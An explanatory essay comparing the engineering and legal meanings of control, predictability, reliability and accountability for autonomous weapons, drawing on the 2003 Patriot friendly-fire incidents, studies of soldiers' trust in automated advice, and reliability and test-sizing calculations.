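# Control, predictability, reliability and accountability as legal and engineering terms for autonomous weapons

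## What is an autonomous weapon, and which law and engineering apply to it?

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and diplomats in Geneva have argued for over ten years about whether the newer kinds require new rules. Much of that debate relies on the terms control, predictability, reliability and accountability. Engineers use these terms for properties they can specify, test and log, while lawyers use them, or similar terms, in the rules that determine who is responsible for an unlawful strike. A weapon can therefore meet one profession's definition of a term without meeting the other's.

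### Which weapons count

States treat the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as the guardian of the law of armed conflict, the rules on how war may be fought (also called international humanitarian law, or IHL). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from late 2025, covers any weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. This definition doesn't require AI, so it includes landmines.

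States agreed on their own description of lethal autonomous weapon systems on 4 September 2026, when a Group of Governmental Experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The text is not legally binding. The convention's review conference closed in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

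The reference to loss of life makes the Geneva wording look narrower than the ICRC's, which counts any application of force. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, on the September 2025 talks, records the objection that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon system. But the word "capable" broadens the wording. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair stated for the record before the paragraph was adopted that only a system's capability counts, not its purpose or primary function. Sari thinks this could extend the definition far enough to make a sensor in a military network part of a "weapon system" merely because its data may be used in an attack.

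The chair also separated targets that people pick from targets that the system picks. If the attackers have identified a specific group of targets, such as one formation, people have done the selecting. If they have specified only a class of targets, and the system determines which members of the class to strike, the definition applies. For example, a gunner who fires a tank-recognising missile at one particular tank has selected the target, but if the gunner sends the same missile to circle over a valley and hit whatever tank turns up, the system selects it.

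In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that regulators should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That may well be right for regulation, but anyone assigning responsibility for a single strike still needs to know whether a person or a machine picked the object it hit, which is the distinction the yes-or-no definition draws.

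Several kinds of weapon in service fit the ICRC's definition, at least in some modes. Close-in weapon systems are fast-firing guns, such as the American Phalanx on warships, that track incoming missiles by radar and shoot at them. Active protection systems protect tanks similarly, typically by launching a small interceptor at an approaching rocket. Certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area, find a target and dive on it. Mines are a cruder example, triggered by a footstep or the weight of a vehicle.

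The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, classed Phalanx, the first item on that list, as "automatic" and reserved "autonomous" for mobile machines that it said did not yet exist. Neither definition above makes that distinction, since both classify weapons by function rather than sophistication. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a "detect-to-engage" sequence that ends in an attack and whose steps include identifying potential targets, ranking them and timing the shot. The US military has fielded weapons that perform every step autonomously.

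The ICRC reports that forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians and under an operator who can call off the attack. Those limits are loosening. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, relays press reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. The piece also relays reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the area chosen for such an attack.

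### What the user does not know at launch

That remark describes the user's position fairly well. The user knows the area and the kind of target, but not which particular target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, because the strike depends on what the weapon senses. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound, or a radio or radar signal. Software or a simple fuse compares the measurement with a target profile, which is a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. If the two match, the weapon applies force, so the immediate cause of the strike is an event in the surroundings after activation.

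In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, people classify active hostile radars as military objectives, build a library of their signals and set the confidence required for a match. A crew can then launch the Harpy without intelligence on any radar's location. It circles, compares the emissions it detects with the library and dives on a confirmed match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. Which radar it destroys depends on which enemy crew switches on its radar, and when. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, leaves more to the machine because it matches camera images against learned features of a target type, and those features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

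A profile can also match the wrong person or object and lead to a wrong engagement, in which the weapon engages a person or object that the user did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack. The ICRC ties the danger to how reliable the weapon is in the actual circumstances and how predictable its effects are. In war, hacking, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other systems add to this danger in a way that peacetime does not reproduce.

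Lawyers disagree about what follows from the user's ignorance. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object. A user can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. At activation nobody has picked that object yet, so the machine must do some of the verification later. He argues that if humans had to complete every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take.

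Sari's objection is strong against the claim that people can finish the whole assessment at launch, but weaker against the ICRC's practical advice to restrict targets, area and duration until the possible outcomes are few enough to judge. Sari himself would hand a task to the machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. Both positions therefore depend on facts that only engineers can supply.

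### Three bodies of law

Suppose a radar-hunting munition dives on the radar of a civilian airport. Three separate legal inquiries may follow.

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions. Whether the attack that ruined the airport radar was lawful depends largely on what its planners checked and could expect, not on the damage alone. Before fielding a new weapon, parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also carry out a legal review under Article 36 to check that the weapon's use would be lawful.

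State responsibility is the set of rules that determine when a state has committed an internationally wrongful act and what it must do as a result. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in articles it adopted in 2001. In outline, a state commits such an act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then usually stop the breach and make reparation, but the rules do not provide for imprisoning anyone.

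International criminal law determines whether a particular person is guilty of a war crime or another international crime and can be imprisoned for it. The central treaty is the Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court. A conviction depends on a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. A state can be liable for a strike even if no individual is guilty. For example, a tribunal might hold that the strike on the airport was unlawful and that the state must pay compensation, while a criminal court acquits everyone who handled the munition because none of them meant to hit a civilian object or knew that the munition would hit one.

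The munition is never accountable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva experts' December draft, states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

### The engineering life cycle

Engineers make most of the relevant choices before a lawyer asks about the airport. They start with a requirement, which states what the weapon must do and where. Here, the weapon must detect radars of the listed types, ignore all others, and break off when the signal stops. They then design an airframe, a receiver and software to meet the requirement. During verification, they check the product against the requirement, for example by playing thousands of recorded signals into the receiver and counting the wrong matches.

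Validation checks whether the weapon suits its real purpose. A munition can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the receiver may match signals to its library perfectly, but the library may include a radar model that civilian airports also use. In the operational test, troops use the weapon in conditions close to those of war. Fielding puts it into units, with manuals and training. Modification covers every later change, such as a new signal library, after which the weapon should go through the earlier checks again. All this evidence supports firm claims only under the operating conditions, meaning the environment, targets, area and duration for which engineers specified and tested the weapon.

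In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, likewise applies from design through testing and fielding to employment (text reproduced in CNAS 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), testers must establish that the weapon works as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and that it completes engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. A change in the system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning, requires new testing.

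Legal judgements then use engineers' results. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a lawful attack depends on an estimate of civilian harm, which is based partly on how well the weapon's autonomous functions select and engage military objectives. Lawyers and engineers often meet during procurement. A note for a side event at the 2026 talks, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews, carry out assurance and specify how humans and machines will interact.

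### Shared words, different questions

When lawyers and engineers do meet, they share only part of a vocabulary. Engineers have ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard that defines general AI terms. Outside engineering, even the term "AI" is used loosely. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) urges people who debate military systems to name the system they mean. It notes that the definition of AI it adopts is legal, not scientific.

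The UN's disarmament office held a webinar on the problem on 7 May 2026, with more than 160 participants. Ulysse Richard, who moderated it, summarised the discussion in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (2026). Some panel members argued that technical fields narrow a term to a single interpretation so that they can measure it, while law, ethics and diplomacy may leave a term open on purpose. Reliability, for example, is in the technical sense a measurable property of a system under specified conditions. This definition lets a panel member separate reliability from trust, which also depends on oversight and on the risk to civilians. Accuracy, another example, is the share of correct predictions on a test set. It is much narrower than predictability, which requires someone to anticipate how the weapon will function across the full range of expected circumstances.

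The contrast between exact engineers and flexible lawyers is too simple. For example, the panel noted that parts of the AI community have given new meanings to established safety-engineering terms, including "safety". Still, the mismatch has consequences. One panel member described vendors who place responsibility for use on the military that deploys their product, while policymakers assume that someone has already designed the product to comply with the law. In Geneva that September, some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict, as the chair acknowledged in the United Nations (2026) transcript, and the final text dropped three of the engineering words.

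| Word | The engineer's question | The lawyer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Can an operator, or a built-in limit, direct and stop the weapon in time? | Did people exercise the human judgement and control that lawful use requires? |
| Predictability | How far can a person say in advance what the weapon will do in given circumstances? | What could and should a person in that position have foreseen? |
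| Reliability | How probable is it that the weapon performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated period? | Was the weapon dependable enough for a lawful attack in this place, on these targets? |
| Accountability | Can investigators reconstruct from records how the weapon came to be built and why it behaved as it did? | Who must answer for the harm, to whom, and with what consequence? |

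## What does it mean to have a weapon under control?

People who argue about autonomous weapons use "control" in at least four senses. Control engineers mean a feedback loop that holds a machine to a chosen value. Human-factors specialists mean a person watching the machine who can step in, and officers mean authority over subordinates. Diplomats in Geneva often mean limits that people set before launch. A weapon can be under control in one sense but not another, as was roughly the case with the American Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

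### Feedback and controllability

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen (the set point) and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Phalanx, the naval gun, works on the same principle. Its radar tracks both the incoming missile and the gun's own bullets, and a computer turns the gun to bring the gap between them to zero, which is the set point. Because the correction depends only on the measured error, the system can correct for causes nobody predicted, such as a gust of wind or a worn barrel.

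Controllability is a more formal property, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined around 1960. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. Engineers describe many machines, at least approximately, by the equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Here x lists the n numbers that make up the machine's state, u lists the inputs, and the matrices A and B describe how the state changes by itself and how the inputs change it. The machine is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the inputs reach every part of the state, directly or through other parts. For example, the state of a cart on a rail is its position and velocity, and its only input is a push. The push directly changes only the velocity, but the velocity changes the position, so one input is enough. In this case B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 0),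 so the matrix has rank 2.

Neither idea covers the choice of target. A gun that has locked onto an airliner and holds its aim perfectly is well controlled in the engineer's sense. Still, Kalman's definition is a useful reason to ask what inputs people have over a weapon. An operator whose only input is a stop button can stop the weapon firing but can't direct it to a different target. This is an analogy, since the rank test applies to linear equations and not to operators' consoles. The definition also sets no deadline, and in air defence most of the difficulty is acting in time.

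### A person who can step in

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and other air-defence systems, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. He describes a scale that includes in-the-loop control, where people keep selected key functions and make most of the decisions. Under supervisory, or on-the-loop, control, the machine runs everything while an operator sets goals, watches a computer's account of events and intervenes when necessary. He reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene. The ICRC's definition is broader and includes guns that a supervisor can switch off.

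In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so a confused operator who does nothing permits a launch that semi-automatic mode would have prevented.

### Authority over people, and limits set before launch

Military command and control is a relation between people. American doctrine defines it, roughly, as the authority and direction that a properly appointed commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Commanders exercise it through orders, reports and rules of engagement, which state when a unit may fire. Lawyers also use the term "effective control" for a state's control over private persons whose conduct they want to attribute to it, or for a commander's control over troops, but neither use refers to operating a machine. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS uses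 "control" in the military sense in its call for states to operate these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control".

The same draft would also have states set limits in advance on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

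Limits on a weapon's active time, number of engagements and target profile can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose that civilian lorries resembling the target profile drive into a valley at an average rate of two an hour. A munition that stays active for three hours will encounter about six of them. One that shuts down after 15 minutes will encounter an average of 0.5, and if the lorries arrive at random, about 61% of flights will encounter none. A cap of one engagement doesn't change those odds, but it prevents a second wrong engagement. Narrowing the target profile would reduce the number of lorries that match it, a benefit that Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* also points out. The group, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomes deactivation mechanisms but cautions against treating them as a solution in themselves.

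If nobody measures the result of a weapon's actions and corrects them, an engineer would call this open-loop control. It works only as well as the forecast it relies on, so the ICRC expects users to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. This is easier when that period is 15 minutes than when it is three hours.

### Four seconds for a veto

If a ship's radar detects a missile 3 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 10 seconds. If the system needs 2 seconds to process the track and the interceptor needs 4 to launch and reach the missile, an operator has 4 seconds to veto the shot. The operator's time to veto is R/v − p − i, where R is the detection range, v the missile's speed, p the processing time and i the interceptor's launch and flight time. For a missile flying at 600 metres per second, the result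 is minus 1 second, so no veto is possible. If the radar detects the slower missile at 6 kilometres instead, the operator has 14 seconds.

Whether a 4-second veto counts as control depends on what control means. The interceptor's guidance loop measures and corrects throughout the flight without input from the operator. No headquarters can receive a report, weigh it and send back an order in 4 seconds, so the chain of command has to act earlier, by choosing the mode and the rules of engagement. Limits set before launch don't depend on the veto. If the crew has restricted the system to objects approaching from seaward at more than 250 metres per second, it won't engage a slow helicopter, even if the operator doesn't respond.

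Supervisory control is the hard case. If an operator has four seconds to veto and pressing the button might take one, three are left to notice the alert, work out what the object is and find a reason to doubt the machine. An operator who has been following the track and knows that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction might manage it, but one who sees only a symbol that the computer has labelled "missile" would have no basis for a veto even with four minutes to decide.

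### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors at them. In the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

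On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), an exchange of coded signals in which a friendly aircraft is supposed to reply. They got no reply and fired, in line with their rules of engagement. By this account people decided to fire, so the engagement doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon at work, but nearly everything they knew came from the machine.

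Each safeguard had failed separately. The software identified anti-radiation missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, using very broad criteria meant to cover the many models worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's interrogator for encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, and lists it as a contributory factor.

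The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they are measured from different moments. If the British figure is right, the crew had time for a second look, but they had been trained to engage early.

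Commanders then tried to add a human check before firing. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's onboard seeker found no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor instead hit and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

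In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life. The trouble was the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Sixty batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of one in a million, two million observations would produce two misclassifications on average.

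### Why the supervision was nominal

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot operator's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The operator doesn't watch the sky, so to disagree with a conclusion they need other information, the habit of looking for it and some reason to think the icon might be wrong. Patriot crews in 2003 were short of all three.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the army that Patriot misclassified tracks, but that this finding never reached training or procedures. After the first Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, its organisational culture stressed "trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills and passed evaluations based on them. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged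 that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed for situational awareness atrophy.

The automatic mode gave operators little to do. Hawley traces its engagement logic to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system that the army built for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. That made sense at the edge of space, where nothing friendly was flying. At lower altitudes, among aircraft, the same logic was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement already under way.

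The general in charge of the army's air-defence school described the other difficulty in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are bad at this job. They lose vigilance when nothing happens for hours, and when something does happen, they are slow to work out what is going on. He wrote much of this down for the army in 1992. He also recalls that American policy already required "positive human control" over such systems, and that developers and users thought having "a warm body" at the console met the requirement.

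His evidence is limited because he was close to the programme, his account vindicates his own warnings, and the sample is small, with two wrong engagements out of 11 (18%). But the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, reached a similar view. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended more operator involvement. Later events also support him. When the army tested revised software designed partly to fix these problems, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent.

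More human involvement also has drawbacks, however. After a Patriot interceptor destroyed the Navy's F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each shot.

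### Do soldiers defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the advice is more reliable. The first tests on soldiers mostly suggest algorithm aversion, although much legal writing assumes that soldiers will show automation bias and approve whatever the machine recommends. Hardly anyone had tested that assumption until recently.

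*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how 236 US Army cadets at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those with right advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

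The cadets also responded to what they heard about testing, as a sensible supervisor should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1%, but this figure deserves less weight because people may keep their first answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

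Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross studied a situation closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets to human decision-makers and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

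A smaller Australian experiment found no significant effect in either direction. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed officer cadets 12 short films each of a person with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and had them shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers then blurred the films, expecting people to rely on the labels when they could not see well. They again found no significant effect, although correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%. This second round had only 27 cadets, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

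The three studies, individually or together, probably undercut the lesson of Patriot less than they seem to.

The participants knew that researchers were watching them, and they worked for minutes rather than through weeks of uneventful shifts. A participant's failure to object never caused a weapon to fire, and no commander had told anyone to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Armies want to buy systems that are nearly always right, but operators stop checking systems of that kind.

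Aversion to automation can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) uses this shootdown and the Patriot incidents to argue that flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents. Both accounts could be right, since a crew may well disbelieve correct data if a poor display makes it hard to read.

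### Tracking and tracing

If a person at the console can be present and alert but still useless, control must depend on something else. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people control their actions when those actions come from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper turns this idea into two conditions for machines.

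The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the operators and the organisation as well as the hardware. If a commander would spare a vehicle because it carries wounded people, the system as a whole must behave differently when wounded people are aboard. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

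A well-designed weapon with tight limits could satisfy both conditions without live human supervision. A weapon could also fail both despite being closely supervised.

One objection is that tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count. A battery commander wants to protect the troops nearby, a pilot wants to get home, and a designer may care most about never missing a missile. Almost any weapon responds to somebody's reasons. In a 2020 paper on cars that can drive themselves, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio replied by ordering reasons according to how close they are to the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to turn left is close, while a society's interest in safe roads is distant. They argue that a system can be under meaningful control while it overrides a close reason in favour of a distant one, as when automatic braking overrides a careless driver. This makes the account more usable,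 because designers can list the reasons at each distance and check which ones the system responds to, but it doesn't settle which reason should take priority. For weapons, the law of armed conflict partly settles this, since no commander's reasons can justify an attack on civilians.

The Tornado case fairly clearly fails the tracking condition. Everyone from the coalition's headquarters to the crew had a strong reason not to shoot down a friendly aircraft, but because the Tornado's IFF was silent, the classification software could not identify the plane as friendly.

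Tracing fails less obviously in the F/A-18 case, because the relevant understanding and the relevant act belonged to different people. The tactical director gave the order without having in mind what it would make the launchers do. Testers had seen the system misclassify tracks, but they took no part in the engagement. An army board still recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

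## What does it mean for a weapon to be reliable, and how is it measured?

Engineers measure reliability against a required function. Both Patriot interceptors that destroyed friendly aircraft in 2003 worked as hardware, because each launched, homed in on an aircraft and brought it down. Whether Patriot as a whole was reliable depends on what the army required it to do. For an autonomous weapon, the hard part is deciding how much of the choice of target to include in the required function.

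### Function, conditions and period

Electropedia's *reliability, measure*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines reliability as the probability of performing as required over a time interval "under given conditions". A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only if the function, conditions and period are stated. A drone that is 98% reliable at staying in the air for two hours in mild weather might do much worse over ten hours or in a sandstorm. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the equipment, the surroundings and the maintenance. The period is usually a time, but it can also be measured in operating cycles or distance, according to a companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability*.

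The simplest model for equipment that runs continuously assumes a constant failure rate. Reliability over a period t is R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures (total operating time divided by the number of failures). If a fleet of drones flies 10,000 hours and suffers 100 failures, the MTBF is 100 hours. A drone has a 98.0% chance of finishing a two-hour flight without a failure and a 90.5% chance of finishing a ten-hour flight. Its chance of lasting the full 100 hours is only 37%, although some people read MTBF as a typical lifetime. Because the model treats an old drone as no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, it suits electronics better than engines, which wear out.

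A warhead can be used only once, so engineers measure its reliability as the share of attempts that succeed. If a weapon needs all of its parts to work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. *One-shot Devices*, part of a manual from the engineering-software company PTC, lists reliabilities of 0.9997 for one kind of thermal battery, 0.9986 for a wire guidance mechanism and 0.9929 for a typical warhead initiation train. A missile that needed only these three parts would work about 99.1% of the time. Reliability falls quickly as parts are added, and a weapon that needs 50 parts, each with a reliability of 0.999, fails about once in 20 attempts.

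### Duds and wrong engagements

*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a report for the US Navy's weapons engineers, defines a dud as a munition or component that failed to function although someone intended it to. This excludes a munition that doesn't explode because its fuze correctly sensed that the conditions for arming were wrong and stayed safe. Duds waste an attack and can kill whoever finds them later, which is one reason why the law on mines and cluster munitions deals with failure rates. A wrong engagement is a different problem because it can happen even when every part of the weapon functions perfectly.

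When people choose a bomb's target, engineers can define the bomb's reliability without considering whether the choice was right. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear facilities. The Pentagon's operational test office reported that they "met release parameters, guided accurately to their aimpoints, and functioned as intended", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. If planners had chosen the wrong building, the bombs would still have been reliable, and any inquiry would have examined the planners' decision. An autonomous weapon is given a target profile instead of an aimpoint, so its specification has to state how much of the target selection the weapon performs.

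Suppose an army launches 100 of the radar-hunting munitions described earlier. Four crash or find nothing, 90 destroy enemy air-defence radars, and six destroy civilian radars that emit the same signal. If the specification requires the munition to find a signal that matches its library and destroy the source, its reliability on these flights is 96%. If it requires the munition to destroy enemy radars and leave all others alone, the figure is 90%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only the first would not know that six civilian radars were destroyed. Even the second is a poor measure of danger, because it would also be 90% if ten munitions had crashed or found nothing and the rest had destroyed enemy radars.

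Specifications often leave such points open, which makes it hard to hold a contractor to them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

### Why safety engineers keep a separate count

Fuze designers have long treated safety and reliability as separate requirements, because a munition that never explodes is safe to store but useless in war. The two often conflict, and improving one normally doesn't improve the other. A safety and arming device keeps a warhead inert during storage, handling and launch, then arms it on the way to the target. Fowler gives two targets for the device: no more than one safety failure in a million, and a reliability of up to 0.995, shown with 90% confidence. A reliability of 0.995 allows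 five failures to explode in a thousand, which is 5,000 times the limit for going off too soon.

The American fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows at most one failure in a million before arming begins. From then until safe separation, when the weapon is far enough from its launcher, it allows one premature arming in a thousand. The standard doesn't cover reliability, and its requirements normally don't apply to the part of the fuze that detects the target. Its failure limits also end once friendly forces no longer need protection, so they protect the crew that launches the weapon but not civilians in the area where it searches for targets.

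The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, covers whole systems, including hazards to the public. It defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. A mistaken engagement that unintentionally kills a civilian seems to fit this definition. A function is safety-critical if its "failure to operate or incorrect operation" would directly cause a severe mishap, so both kinds of failure count, each according to its consequences.

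Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. Any hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and its risk remains "medium" even if the probability is below one in a million. The preferred remedy is to design the hazard out. The last is training and procedures, which engineers should not rely on alone for the most severe hazards. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy applies the same standard to target selection to reduce the risk of an "unintended engagement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

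### What a run of successes proves

A weapon that works with probability R has probability Rⁿ of passing all n independent trials. To have confidence C that a weapon's reliability is at least R, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a reliability of only R would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), rounded up.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
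|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

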